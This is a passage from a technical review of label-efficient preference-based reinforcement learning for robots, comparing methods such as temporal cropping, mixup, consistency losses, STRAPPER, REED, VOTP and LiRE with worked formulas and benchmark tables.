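They found the same pattern in two manipulation tasks, Window Open with 400 labels and Hammer with 10,000. The Hammer result shows that cropping can help even when the label budget isn't very small. Cropping also helped in Window Open, where crops should sometimes reverse the correct label, so either reversals were rare or the extra reward for approaching the window did no harm. However, the scripted teacher gave partial credit in both tasks, so these results don't show whether cropping helps when a teacher judges only the outcome.

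Shorter crops vary more and share fewer steps, so they are harder to memorize, but they also reverse more labels. If the shortest crop covered only half the segment, two crops might have no steps in common. Park and colleagues tested crop-length ranges of 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps on Walker-walk with 100 labels, adding cropping but not pseudo-labels to PEBBLE. The range is half the difference between the longest and shortest crop, so SURF's usual lengths of 45 to 55 correspond to a range of 5.

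All four ranges improved on PEBBLE, though a range of 20 did slightly worse than 10. The choice of range matters little on Walker-walk, but this is an easy case for cropping because a walker earns reward at every step. A range of 20 could be much more harmful in a task like Button Press.

Mu and colleagues reused cropping and pseudo-labels in their own method. In a test on Quadruped-run, again with the teacher that guesses on close pairs, removing both techniques lowered the performance of their method and of the PEBBLE-based methods they compared it with. Together, the two techniques were still useful when many of the teacher's answers were guesses, but the test can't show how much of the benefit came from cropping.

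### Changing the states instead

Cropping changes which steps the network sees and leaves the steps themselves alone. Park and colleagues compared it with two augmentations that alter the numbers in each state, both borrowed from earlier work on training policies:

- Random amplitude scaling multiplies the state by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2.
- Gaussian noise adds a random number with a standard deviation of 1 to every entry of the state.

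Scaling and noise each use a single random draw for the whole segment. On Walker-walk with 100 labels, scaling improved PEBBLE, but by less than cropping did. Noise made PEBBLE worse, which the researchers attributed to the noisy inputs.

The walker's state helps explain the difference, because it describes the orientation of each body part by a cosine and a sine. These lie between −1 and 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 is as large as the signal. Scaling is gentler and keeps the entries in proportion, but it produces states that no real walker could be in, such as one with a cosine of 1.2. Cropping avoids this because every state in a crop is one that the robot visited.

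Both alterations also assume that the teacher's answer doesn't depend on the quantities they change. In Walker-walk it does, because the ground-truth reward depends on torso height and forward speed. Suppose one walker moves at 1.0 meters per second and the other at 0.8. If the algorithm scales the first by 0.8 and the second by 1.2, their speeds become 0.8 and 0.96. The second walker is now faster, but the first is still labeled as preferred.

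Park and colleagues also combined each of these augmentations with cropping, but neither combination improved on cropping alone. Scaling may add little once the network is trained on varied crops, but they tested only one task and one label budget.

### Cropping with camera images

A robot that learns from camera images receives no list of joint angles and speeds to scale, but cropping still works because it only selects which frames to use. Park and colleagues tested the full SURF method on three locomotion tasks with color images of 84 by 84 pixels, replacing PEBBLE's usual policy-learning algorithm with DrQ-v2, which learns from images.

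With the same number of labels, SURF significantly outperformed PEBBLE. On Walker-walk, SURF with 200 labels performed about as well as DrQ-v2 trained directly on the ground-truth reward.

Park and colleagues cropped less for two of the three tasks. Cheetah-run kept the usual lengths of 45 to 55 steps out of 60, but Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk used crops of 48 to 52 steps out of 54. By the same count as before, one label in those two tasks gives 135 distinct pairs of crops instead of 1,441. The experiment compared PEBBLE only with the full method, so it doesn't show how much cropping contributed. They suggested also altering the images themselves, but left this for later work.

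### Mixing two labeled pairs

A later approach uses mixup, a technique from image classification, to blend two labeled pairs into new examples. *Continuous Transition* (2020) explains that mixup interpolates both the inputs and the targets of two training examples by the same ratio. The blended examples lie outside the range of real data, and training on them discourages overfitting.

Heo and colleagues (2025) brought this idea to robot preferences in *Mixing corrupted preferences for robust and feedback-efficient preference-based reinforcement learning*. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, describe their method as generating linear combinations of preferences. For two labeled pairs and a ratio $\eta$ between 0 and 1, such a combination is

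$$\tilde\sigma^i = \eta\,\sigma_1^i+(1-\eta)\,\sigma_2^i \quad (i=0,1), \qquad \tilde y = \eta\,y_1+(1-\eta)\,y_2.$$

The new first segment is a step-by-step blend of the two old first segments, and the new second segment is the same kind of blend of the two old second segments. If the labels are 1 and 0 and $\eta=0.7$, the blended label is 0.7. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the second segment a 70 percent chance of being preferred.

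#### What mixing assumes

Cropping relies on the label staying the same, while mixing relies on a stronger assumption about the reward, that the label changes in proportion to the blend. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) blends whole trajectories in a similar way to create extra rankings, and notes that these match the expert's ranking if the reward is linear in the state features.

Many robot rewards are not linear, so blending two segments can produce a wrong label. Suppose a task rewards the gripper for being close to a handle, and one segment ends with the gripper 10 centimeters to the left of the handle and another with it 10 centimeters to the right. Both attempts failed, but an equal blend puts the gripper exactly on the handle. If both segments lost their comparisons, the blend is also labeled as a loser, and the model learns to give a low reward for reaching the handle.

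A blended label can be wrong even when the reward is linear. If both labels favor the second segment, the blended second segment wins too. If the labels disagree, the outcome depends on the size of each win, which the labels do not record. Suppose the second segment wins the first comparison by 2 and loses the other by 6. With $\eta=0.7$, the blended difference is $0.7\times 2-0.3\times 6=-0.4$, so the blended first segment should win with a probability of about 0.6, but the blended label of 0.7 favors the second.

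#### Mixing when some labels are wrong

Heo and colleagues intended mixing partly as a defense against mistaken labels, which is why their paper's title refers to corrupted preferences. Blending weakens the effect of each mistake. For example, the teacher might answer 0 for a pair whose correct label is 1. If a blend gives this pair a weight of 0.3 and a correctly labeled pair with $y=1$ a weight of 0.7, the blended target is 0.7. The model is then less likely to fit the wrong answer with full confidence.

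However, the wrong answer also enters every blend that includes its pair. Xie and colleagues warned that false preferences can spread this way and degrade learning, though they did not test Heo and colleagues' method.

Hosseini and colleagues tested mixing with labels from four simulated experts, each of whom judged different pairs. When one expert systematically preferred the worse segment, mixing left the success rate on Sweep Into near zero, no better than PEBBLE. Their own method, which learns how far to trust each expert, reached about 85 percent, and RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, reached roughly half that. The test was harsh for mixing, which Heo and colleagues designed to handle scattered mistakes, not an expert who is consistently wrong.

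A second test replaced the hostile expert with one whose answers carried no information. Every method then learned something on Sweep Into, but mixing still finished below RIME. Random mistakes are closer to what mixing was meant for, so this result is stronger evidence against it than the hostile-expert test. Still, this is only one task, and it tests robustness to mistakes, not how much mixing helps when labels are correct but scarce.

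### Changing the target along with the segment

Some alterations clearly change how good a behavior is, and the training target can change with them. *RoboLongR* (October 2026) trains a reward model for long manipulation tasks this way. The model learns from recorded demonstrations instead of comparisons, and each frame has its own target.

The algorithm keeps the original recordings and adds three kinds of altered copies. Some have shuffled frames, some run backward for a stretch, and some contain a piece spliced in from another recording. Each kind gets new targets. In a shuffled copy, for example, the opening frames keep their targets and the rest get zero, while rewound frames take the targets of the frames they came from. This teaches the model that undoing a step loses progress, which cropping cannot do.

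A preference label is harder to adjust in this way. It records that A beat B, but not by how much or because of which steps, so an algorithm can't tell from the label alone whether A would still win after a cut. A scripted teacher in a simulator could judge each crop again, but asking a human to do so would use another label from the budget each time.

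## Consistency losses and near-identical segments with opposite labels

Temporal cropping shortens the segments in a labeled pair and keeps the teacher's label. A consistency loss extends this idea to unlabeled pairs by training the reward model to predict the same preference for a pair and slightly altered copies of it.

Papers on robot learning also use "consistency" to mean training a network to predict the robot's next state. This teaches a reward model the effect of each action, while matching predictions on altered copies teaches it to ignore small differences.

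### Equal predictions for altered copies

Plain consistency regularization takes an unlabeled pair $x$ and makes two randomly altered copies, $x'$ and $x''$. If $P(x)$ is the predicted probability that the second segment in a pair is better, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CR}} = \big(P(x')-P(x'')\big)^2.$$

The consistency loss is the squared difference between two predictions, so predictions of 0.8 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.04, and equal predictions give zero. It uses no pseudo-label or confidence threshold, and it doesn't indicate which segment is better. A reward model that gave every step the same reward would have zero consistency loss. The model therefore has to learn the ranking from the teacher's labels, and the consistency loss then spreads that ranking to similar inputs. *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same squared difference to the predicted rewards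 for two altered copies of a single state and action, without using preferences.

Two other methods combine consistency with pseudo-labels. FixMatch, the image-recognition method behind SURF, takes the pseudo-label from a lightly altered pair and trains on a heavily altered copy. In Noisy Student, one reward model labels the unlabeled pairs, and a new model trains on altered copies of those pairs along with the teacher's labels. The new model then labels the pairs in the next round.

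In *STRAPPER*, Kang, He and colleagues (2023) added each of these three methods to PEBBLE and compared them with confident pseudo-labels alone, the approach in SURF. They altered each segment by multiplying its states by a random number between 0.995 and 1.005. This range is much narrower than the 0.8 to 1.2 that Park and colleagues tried on Walker-walk, so FixMatch's light and heavy alterations can differ only slightly.

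| Task | Labels | Unlabeled pairs | Result for the three consistency methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 100 | 1,000 | Better than PEBBLE, and at least about as good as pseudo-labels alone |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 100,000 | Same as Walker-walk |
| Window Open | 400 | 4,000 | Poor |
| Button Press | 2,000 | 200,000 | Poor |

The amount of unlabeled data doesn't explain the split, because each kind of task had one small pool and one large one. However, each method had only three runs per task, enough to detect only large differences.

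### One fatal step

Kang and colleagues blamed the poor results on what they call the similarity trap, which they illustrated with self-driving cars. Clip A shows a car driving straight, and clip B shows a car that weaves but avoids pedestrians. A person prefers A. Clip A′ is the same as A except for one moment when the car fails to avoid a pedestrian, so the person prefers B to A′. The pairs (A, B) and (A′, B) are almost identical but have opposite labels. If a consistency loss treats one pair as an altered copy of the other, it pushes their predictions together and makes at least one of them worse.

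Comparing A directly with A′ is also difficult. Because the two clips are nearly identical, a partly trained reward model gives the pair a pseudo-label close to 0.5. If the next model trains on that label, it learns to give the collision little weight.

PEBBLE's reward model would fit these clips poorly even without a consistency loss. Each reward lies between −1 and 1, so changing one step can lower a segment's total by at most 2. If the model ranks A above B and A′ below B, A's lead over B must be less than 2, or an average of 0.04 per step over 50 steps. In the best case, A is ahead of B by 1 and A′ is behind by 1, and the model assigns each correct label a probability of only 0.73. Poor performance on tasks with fatal steps could therefore come from the bound on the rewards.

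### Expansion and separation

The similarity trap conflicts with a standard theoretical explanation of why training on pseudo-labels works. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studies a classifier that fits pseudo-labels while giving the same answer for altered copies of each input. It proves that, under two assumptions, the classifier can become more accurate than its pseudo-labels.

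Expansion means that any small group of examples from one class has many neighbors in the same class. Two examples are neighbors if slight alterations can turn both into the same input. A small group of wrongly labeled examples therefore has a larger number of correctly labeled neighbors. Since the classifier has to give neighbors the same answer, it fits more of the labels by correcting the group than by spreading the group's mistake.

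Separation means that very few examples have altered copies that belong to a different class. Without it, a loss that pushes neighboring examples toward the same label would also overwrite correct labels. In preference learning, each example is a pair of segments, and the classes are "first better" and "second better".

Let $e_{\text{pl}}$ be the error rate of the pseudo-labels, $\mu$ the share of examples that violate separation, and $c$ the factor by which neighborhoods expand. Wei and colleagues showed that the trained classifier's error rate is at most

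$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,e_{\text{pl}}+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

Suppose that 10 percent of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong and $c=6$, a value that Wei and colleagues derived for some simple distributions. The bound is then 4 percent plus $2.4\mu$. If no pairs violated separation, training would remove at least 60 percent of the errors. The theorem still guarantees an improvement if fewer than 2.5 percent of pairs violate it.

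Kang and colleagues argued that separation does not hold for preferences, partly because a segment has far fewer dimensions than an image, so a small change is more likely to alter its rank. But the bound weakens gradually as fatal steps become more common, so a few of them would not make it useless.

Near-ties also violate separation, even without a fatal step. Suppose the difference between two segments' total rewards follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and an alteration can shift it by up to 0.5. About 4 percent of pairs are then close enough for the alteration to reverse which segment has the higher total, which exceeds the 2.5 percent limit. These reversals do little harm because the two segments are almost equally good. The theorem gives them the same weight as a reversal caused by a collision, so it is a poor guide to how much worse the policy would become.

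### Peer regularization

Kang and colleagues' proposed solution, STRAPPER, also trains a series of reward models. Each model predicts the probability that the second segment is better from a scaled copy of an unlabeled pair, and the next model uses that probability as the pseudo-label for the original pair. STRAPPER also crops segments as SURF does and adds a term called peer regularization:

$$L_{\text{peer}}=\mathbb{E}\big[L(x,\tilde y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(x_1,\tilde y_2)\big].$$

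Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\tilde y$ is either the teacher's label or a pseudo-label. The subtracted term matches one randomly drawn pair, $x_1$, with the label of another, $\tilde y_2$. That label contains no information about $x_1$, so the loss penalizes the model for predicting it well. Liu and Guo (2019) designed this loss in *Peer Loss Functions* for classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels.

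#### Why predictions become certain

The formula becomes much simpler with the Bradley-Terry model. Let $d$ be the second segment's total predicted reward minus the first's, and let $q$ be the average label. Averaged over the randomly drawn labels, the loss for one pair is

$$(q-\tilde y)\,d.$$

The average label should be close to 0.5, since the order of the segments in a pair is arbitrary. If the second segment is better, the loss is then $-0.5d$, which keeps falling as the gap $d$ grows. The gradient's magnitude stays at 0.5 however large the gap is, whereas with ordinary cross-entropy it shrinks toward zero. *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) proved a similar result for any number of classes: under certain conditions, a prediction that gives every class a nonzero probability cannot minimize this loss.

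Peer regularization strengthens whatever preference is already in the pseudo-label. Kang and colleagues expected the greater certainty to help the model tell similar segments apart, but it can also reinforce a wrong preference. A pseudo-label of 0.6 would normally train the model toward a probability of 0.6, but with peer regularization it pushes the probability toward 1. A pseudo-label of 0.4 pushes it toward 0, even if the second segment is better. A pseudo-label of exactly 0.5 has no effect, so it cannot teach the model that a collision matters.

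The similarity trap also conflicts with an assumption in the theory behind peer loss. Liu and Guo assumed that every example of a class is equally likely to be mislabeled. Kang and colleagues argued that this holds for STRAPPER because its mistakes come from training and not from the data. But if the similarity trap is real, mistakes concentrate on pairs that closely resemble others with the opposite label.

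Zhu, Liu and Liu (2020) analyzed this kind of uneven error in *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*. In a two-class problem, peer loss effectively gives a group of examples the weight $1-2e$, where $e$ is the group's error rate, assumed to be the same for both classes. Easy pairs with 5 percent wrong labels would have a weight of 0.9, and harder pairs with 40 percent wrong labels would have 0.2. If 80 percent of the labels in a group are wrong, the weight is −0.6, so training pushes the model toward the wrong answers. Peer loss therefore helps least on pairs with high error rates, which are the ones STRAPPER most needs it for.

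#### Why it hurt on locomotion

STRAPPER matched or beat SURF on four manipulation tasks (Window Open, Button Press, Drawer Open and Door Open), again with three runs each. On Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, adding peer regularization made performance worse. Kang and colleagues suggested that small differences rarely cause failure in locomotion, so the regularization had little to correct, and that it made the robot explore less, though they did not measure exploration.

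Another possible explanation comes from the simplified loss, which is linear in the reward of every step. When rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this loss is lowest when each reward is at a limit. States and actions get 1 if they appear mostly in winning segments and −1 if they appear mostly in losing ones. A walker moving at a moderate speed might win most of its comparisons and receive the same reward as a faster one, so the policy would earn little extra reward by speeding up. Training stops before the rewards become this extreme, but peer regularization pushes them toward the limits. The damage should be smaller in Window Open, where the score depends only on whether the window opens.

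### Does the evidence support the diagnosis?

The results fit the similarity trap. Consistency losses did well on locomotion, where a small slip rarely ruins a segment, and poorly on manipulation, where precision matters. But Kang and colleagues did not count near-identical pairs with opposite labels in any task. They inferred from the poor manipulation results that such pairs are more common there, and those are the same results the trap is meant to explain.

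The alterations were probably too small to reverse many labels. Scaling a state by 0.5 percent moves the gripper and the handle in proportion, so if they are 10 centimeters apart, the distance between them changes by at most half a millimeter. Meta-World typically tolerates errors of several centimeters. The consistency loss therefore seldom compared pairs with clearly different correct labels, although it could still have made the reward model too insensitive to small movements.

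The scripted teacher's partial credit also makes near-identical segments less likely to get opposite labels than the driving example suggests, because one bad step has little influence on a 50-step total. A slip matters if it has lasting effects, for example if the gripper misses the handle and the window stays closed, but then the two segments differ for many steps and are no longer nearly identical. A human teacher who rejects a whole segment because of one collision would be a much better test of this problem.

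STRAPPER's success is weak evidence for the similarity trap diagnosis because STRAPPER differs from SURF in its consistency method, its use of probabilities as pseudo-labels, and its peer regularization. Adding only peer regularization to SURF would show whether that term helps even without a consistency loss. If it does, its benefit would not depend on the similarity trap.

A simulator also allows a more direct test, because the scripted teacher could label both the original pairs and their altered copies. This would show how often the alterations reverse a preference in each task, and researchers could then train with and without the reversed pairs. Until someone runs this test, the safest conclusion is that consistency losses with this scaling did poorly on two manipulation tasks, and that near-identical segments with opposite labels are one possible reason.

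### Learning to predict the next state

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023) used consistency over time in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. Their method, REED, trains part of the reward model to predict what happens after each action, which is already in the robot's own recordings. It makes no altered copies and assigns no pseudo-labels.

For each recorded step, REED does the following:

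1. One network turns the current state into a vector, a second does the same for the action, and a third combines the two vectors into one.
2. A single linear layer uses the combined vector to predict the vector of the next state.
3. The state network computes the actual vector of the next state.
4. Training makes the predicted vector point in nearly the same direction as the actual one.

The reward model uses the same networks, plus a linear layer that converts the combined vector into a reward. In each feedback session, REED first trains the networks to predict next states, then copies them into the reward model. The reward model then trains on the teacher's labels as in PEBBLE, so it doesn't have to learn how the robot moves from those labels. If two actions lead to similar outcomes, their vectors should be similar, so a label that raises the reward for one also tends to raise it for the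 other.

This training uses far more data than the labels provide. Fifty labels cover at most 5,000 steps of behavior, while a walker has generated roughly 200,000 by the last feedback session. REED is also more likely to detect a fatal step than a loss that trains the model to ignore small differences, because a collision changes what happens next.

#### When the representation collapses

REED can fail when successive states are too similar. The network can then make its predictions match by giving every state the same vector, which contains no information about the robot. In Meta-World, the average cosine similarity between recorded states was 0.9, where 1 means two states point in the same direction. REED's simpler version, distillation, often collapsed this way on the manipulation tasks.

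The contrastive version also requires the network to distinguish the true next state from other states in the batch. A network that gave every state the same vector could do no better than chance, so this version was more robust. With camera images, the average similarity was 0.7, and Metcalf and colleagues observed no collapse in either version.

### Fifty labels or five hundred?

Metcalf and colleagues reported that REED with 50 labels matched existing methods with 500 on three locomotion tasks. The table shows their results with an error-free scripted teacher, averaged over ten runs. A score of 1 means the policy earned as much ground-truth reward, on average over training, as one trained directly on that reward. Faster learning and a better final policy therefore both raise the score.

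| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
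| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | Collapsed | 0.49 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | Collapsed | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Collapsed | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | Collapsed | 0.47 |

The paper's main table probably swaps two entries for Quadruped-walk with 50 labels. It gives contrastive REED a score of 0.31 and a rival method, Meta-Reward-Net, 0.83. But the appendix gives contrastive REED 0.83, with the same standard deviation that the main table lists for Meta-Reward-Net, and the abstract also cites 83 percent.

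The tenfold saving holds for only some comparisons. On Quadruped-walk, both versions of REED with 50 labels beat PEBBLE with 500. REED scored lower than PEBBLE on Walker-walk, 0.66 against 0.74, and on Cheetah-run, 0.70 against 0.86. Other methods with 500 labels were sometimes much better. Meta-Reward-Net, which uses the policy's performance to update the reward model, reached 1.10 on Quadruped-walk, and so did RUNE, which sends the robot to explore where its reward networks disagree.

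#### The comparison with SURF

With equal numbers of labels, REED beat SURF on all three locomotion tasks, by 0.08 to 0.38. On manipulation, the contrastive version was ahead by 0.09 on Button Press with 2,500 labels and slightly behind in the other three cases. The standard deviations in these four comparisons were 0.13 to 0.29, so none has a clear winner.

The locomotion comparison probably favors REED. Metcalf and colleagues gave REED its own learning rate and batch size for most tasks but kept SURF's original settings, which Park and colleagues had chosen for budgets of at least 100 labels. On Cheetah-run, SURF scored 0.55 with 50 labels and only 0.56 with 500, while plain PEBBLE improved from 0.35 to 0.86. The pseudo-labels held SURF back at 500 labels, which suggests that their threshold or weight was poorly chosen.

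#### What produced the gains

REED also changes the architecture of PEBBLE's reward model to process states and actions separately before combining them. To isolate the effect of this change, Metcalf and colleagues tested the new architecture without next-state prediction. On Walker-walk with 500 labels, it scored 0.68, below PEBBLE's 0.74 and far below contrastive REED's 0.90, so the gain there came from predicting the next state.

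On two manipulation tasks, Button Press and Sweep Into, however, the new architecture may explain most of REED's improvement over PEBBLE, although Metcalf and colleagues concluded that it made no meaningful difference overall. On Button Press with 2,500 labels, the architecture alone scored 0.58, compared with 0.37 for PEBBLE and 0.49 for contrastive REED. It also scored higher than REED on Button Press with every larger label budget, and on Sweep Into with 2,500 labels.

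The REED experiments also compared the two kinds of consistency directly, using camera images on the locomotion tasks. REED trains the network to predict the next state, while the alternative trained it to give an image and an altered copy of it similar vectors. On Walker-walk with 50 labels, the alternative scored 0.06, the same as PEBBLE, while the two versions of REED scored 0.18 and 0.28. With 1,000 labels, the alternative scored 0.46 and PEBBLE 0.11, but REED scored 0.61 to 0.68. Averaged over all label budgets, REED was ahead on all three tasks, though only narrowly on Cheetah-run, where every method did badly.

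Metcalf and colleagues pointed out that REED and SURF could also work together. Next-state prediction would shape the reward model's representation, while pseudo-labels would give it more comparisons to train on. Their experiments tested the methods only separately.

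## Pseudo-labels and extra pairs from other sources

SURF and STRAPPER both train a reward model on labels produced by a reward model, so the labeling model's mistakes can become training targets. Other methods get their extra labels elsewhere. One compares clips using a network trained on ordinary videos, and another derives new preferences from the order implied by the teacher's answers. The rest make assumptions about unlabeled behavior or generate new clips.

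### Matching clips by how they look

Luu and colleagues designed VOTP (Video-based Optimal Transport Preference) for offline learning with about ten labels. People judge a clip by what they see, so VOTP assumes that an unlabeled clip that looks like a preferred one is probably good too. It assigns all its pseudo-labels before the reward model starts training:

1. Render each segment as a short video and pass it to a pretrained video network, which turns it into a vector.
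2. For an unlabeled pair, measure the distance from each of its two vectors to the vector of every labeled segment.
3. Use these distances to match labeled segments to unlabeled ones by optimal transport.
4. Pass the teacher's preferences along the matches to get a score between −1 and 1.
5. Keep the pair if the score is at least a threshold $\tau_P$ away from zero, and discard it otherwise.

The reward model then trains on the teacher's labels and the pseudo-labels together. It takes states and actions as input, so only the labeling step needs video.

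Optimal transport finds the way to move material from one set of places to another that minimizes the sum of each amount times the distance it moves. Here, each of the $N$ labeled segments starts with an amount $1/N$, and each of the $M$ unlabeled segments must receive $1/M$. The plan $\mu_{ii'}$ gives the amount that moves from labeled segment $i$ to unlabeled segment $i'$. In the best plan, most of the material moves between segments that look alike. VOTP approximates this plan with Sinkhorn's algorithm, which is fast but spreads the material a little more evenly.

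To carry over the preferences, let $R_{ij}$ be −1 if the teacher preferred labeled segment $i$ to $j$, 1 if the teacher preferred $j$, and 0 if the two tied or the teacher never compared them. The score for unlabeled segments $i'$ and $j'$ is

$$S(i',j')=\sum_{i,j} R_{ij}\,\big(\mu_{ii'}\mu_{jj'}-\mu_{ij'}\mu_{ji'}\big).$$

The first product is large when $i$ matches $i'$ and $j$ matches $j'$, and the second is large when $i$ matches $j'$ and $j$ matches $i'$. VOTP divides $S$ by its largest possible value, $S_{\max}$, which is $1/N^2$ times the number of nonzero entries in $R$. A negative score means the first unlabeled segment is better.

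Suppose there is one labeled pair, in which the teacher preferred the first clip, and the transport plan is as follows:

| | Unlabeled clip 1 | Unlabeled clip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled clip 1 (preferred) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Labeled clip 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The difference between the two products is $0.4\times0.4-0.1\times0.1=0.15$. The sum counts the labeled pair once in each order, and each order contributes −0.15, so the raw score is −0.30. $R$ has two nonzero entries and $N=2$, so $S_{\max}=2/4=0.5$. The normalized score is $-0.30/0.5=-0.6$, and VOTP labels the first unlabeled clip as preferred.

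#### What the score measures

In Luu and colleagues' main experiments, VOTP matches one unlabeled pair at a time, which makes the formula much simpler. Let $f$ be the share of the first clip's material that comes from labeled clips that won their comparisons. If every labeled pair has a winner, the normalized score is

$$S_{\text{norm}}=1-2f.$$

In the example, $f=0.8$ and the score is −0.6. Ten labels give 20 labeled clips. To find an exact transport plan, we could sort these by how much closer they are to the first unlabeled clip than to the second, then match the top ten to the first unlabeled clip and the other ten to the second. If eight of the top ten are winners, the score is again −0.6. Sinkhorn's algorithm splits borderline clips between the two unlabeled clips.

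This version of the score does not account for which clip each winner beat. A slow walk that beat a fall counts as a winner, and a fast walk that lost to a run counts as a loser. So an unlabeled pair that resembles these two clips could be wrongly labeled as favoring the slow walk, even though the teacher made no mistake.

The score also depends only on which of the two unlabeled clips is closer to each labeled one. It can pass the threshold even when both clips show behavior unlike anything the teacher has judged, because the plan still has to match all the material.

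#### Encoders, similarity and thresholds

VOTP's default video network is S3D, which was trained on HowTo100M, a large collection of videos of everyday human activities. Luu and colleagues compared it with two other video networks, VideoCLIP and InternVideo, and with two networks that process single images, R3M and CLIP. The video networks generally did better, especially on a walking robot and on Door Open, probably because they capture motion as well as posture. S3D performed well across tasks despite being much smaller than the other video networks. It has 31 million parameters, compared with 208 million for VideoCLIP and 478 million for InternVideo.

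They also replaced optimal transport with three simpler rules based on the same vectors:

- Copy the label of the most similar labeled pair.
- Average the vectors of all winners and of all losers, and compare each new clip with the two averages.
- Average all the labels, weighted by similarity.

VOTP clearly outperformed all three. Comparing with averages did worse than copying the nearest label, which Luu and colleagues attributed to the loss of fine detail. The weighted average did better than copying in some tasks but was less stable than VOTP. One advantage of transport is that a clip that looks fairly similar to everything can't receive most of the matches, because each unlabeled clip must receive exactly half of the material.

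Raising the threshold $\tau_P$ generally improved the policy, although the highest value slightly hurt performance on one hopping dataset. The pool of unlabeled pairs has a fixed size because rendering video takes time, so a stricter threshold leaves fewer pairs for training. Luu and colleagues tuned the threshold by domain, using 0.15 or 0.2 for locomotion and 0.35 to 0.45 for manipulation. By the formula above, a pair passes at 0.2 if at least 60 percent of one clip's material comes from winners, and at 0.4 if at least 70 percent does.

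#### How accurate the labels were

With ten labels, VOTP averaged a normalized score of 92.8 on four locomotion datasets and a success rate of 67.6 percent on four manipulation tasks. The same policy-learning algorithm trained on the ten labels alone averaged 65.3 on locomotion and 31.0 percent on manipulation. Setting every reward to zero worked better on manipulation than using the ten labels alone, with an average success rate of 51.4 percent.

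Luu and colleagues also checked the pseudo-labels against the scripted teacher. The table's last column shows the result when the extra pairs had correct labels from the scripted teacher.

| Dataset | Correct pseudo-labels | Score with VOTP | Score with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 90.3% | 105.7 | 101.9 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 98.8% | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 93.6% | 108.1 | 109.6 |
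| Door Open | 93.1% | 84.0 | 90.4 |
| Drawer Open | 97.4% | 71.2 | 80.4 |
| Plate Slide | 95.2% | 57.6 | 62.4 |
| Sweep Into | 67.0% | 57.6 | 59.0 |

Label accuracy was above 90 percent except on Sweep Into, where a third of the labels were wrong. The policy there still did almost as well as one trained on correct labels, but this is weak evidence of robustness because reward quality has little effect on success with this dataset. Success was 46.6 percent with zero reward and 65.6 percent with the true reward.

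In another test, Luu and colleagues changed the lighting, textures or background of only the unlabeled videos. Average success on two tasks was between 73.6 and 81.6 percent, compared with 77.6 percent without changes. Neither the reward model nor the policy received the altered images, so the test shows that the pseudo-labels were robust to these changes, but not that a policy would be.

VOTP relies only on what the camera shows. The locomotion rewards in D4RL penalize energy use, so two gaits that look alike but require different effort can earn different rewards. The video network may also fail to capture details that matter to the teacher, such as a small gap between gripper and handle. Luu and colleagues warned that any bias in this network can carry over to the learned reward and the policy.

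### Ranking clips instead of comparing separate pairs

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduced LiRE, which uses the teacher's answers to build ranked lists of clips. A ranking avoids treating a good clip as bad just because it lost to a better one. LiRE uses ordinary preference labels and needs no unlabeled data.

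LiRE adds segments to the list one at a time. The teacher first compares the new segment with one in the middle of the list. If the new one is better, the search continues in the upper half, and if it is worse, in the lower half. If the two are equal, they share a place. Each comparison halves the remaining list, so placing a tenth segment in a list of nine takes at most four comparisons.

| Segment added | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
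|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons needed, at most | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Ordering ten segments therefore takes at most 25 comparisons. The list gives a label for every pair in it, or $10\times9/2=45$ pairs. Asking about 25 separate pairs would give 25 labels but cover 50 different segments, so LiRE produces more labeled pairs but trains the reward model on less varied segments.

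The extra pairs also contain information about how strong a preference is. If C is preferred to B and B is preferred to A, the reward model has to score C farther above A than above B. Separate pairs don't provide this information because each segment appears in only one comparison.

#### The gain from the lists

LiRE also changes the Bradley-Terry formula. It makes every reward positive and uses the totals directly instead of their exponentials:

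$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]=\frac{\hat r(\sigma^1)}{\hat r(\sigma^0)+\hat r(\sigma^1)},$$

where $\hat r(\sigma)$ is a segment's total predicted reward. To predict a preference with a probability of 75 percent, the exponential rule always needs a difference of about 1.1 between the totals. The linear rule needs one total to be three times the other, such as 3 against 1 or 30 against 10. It therefore produces larger differences among high-reward segments, which helps the policy distinguish good behavior from the best.

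Choi and colleagues tested each change separately on Meta-World datasets, which they collected themselves because policies on D4RL can score well even with wrong rewards. The table shows success rates in percent with 500 labels, averaged over six runs.

| Task | Separate pairs, exponential | Lists, exponential | Separate pairs, linear | Lists, linear (LiRE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Close | 10 | 23 | 11 | 52 |
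| Dial Turn | 50 | 66 | 77 | 79 |
| Lever Pull | 51 | 58 | 70 | 96 |

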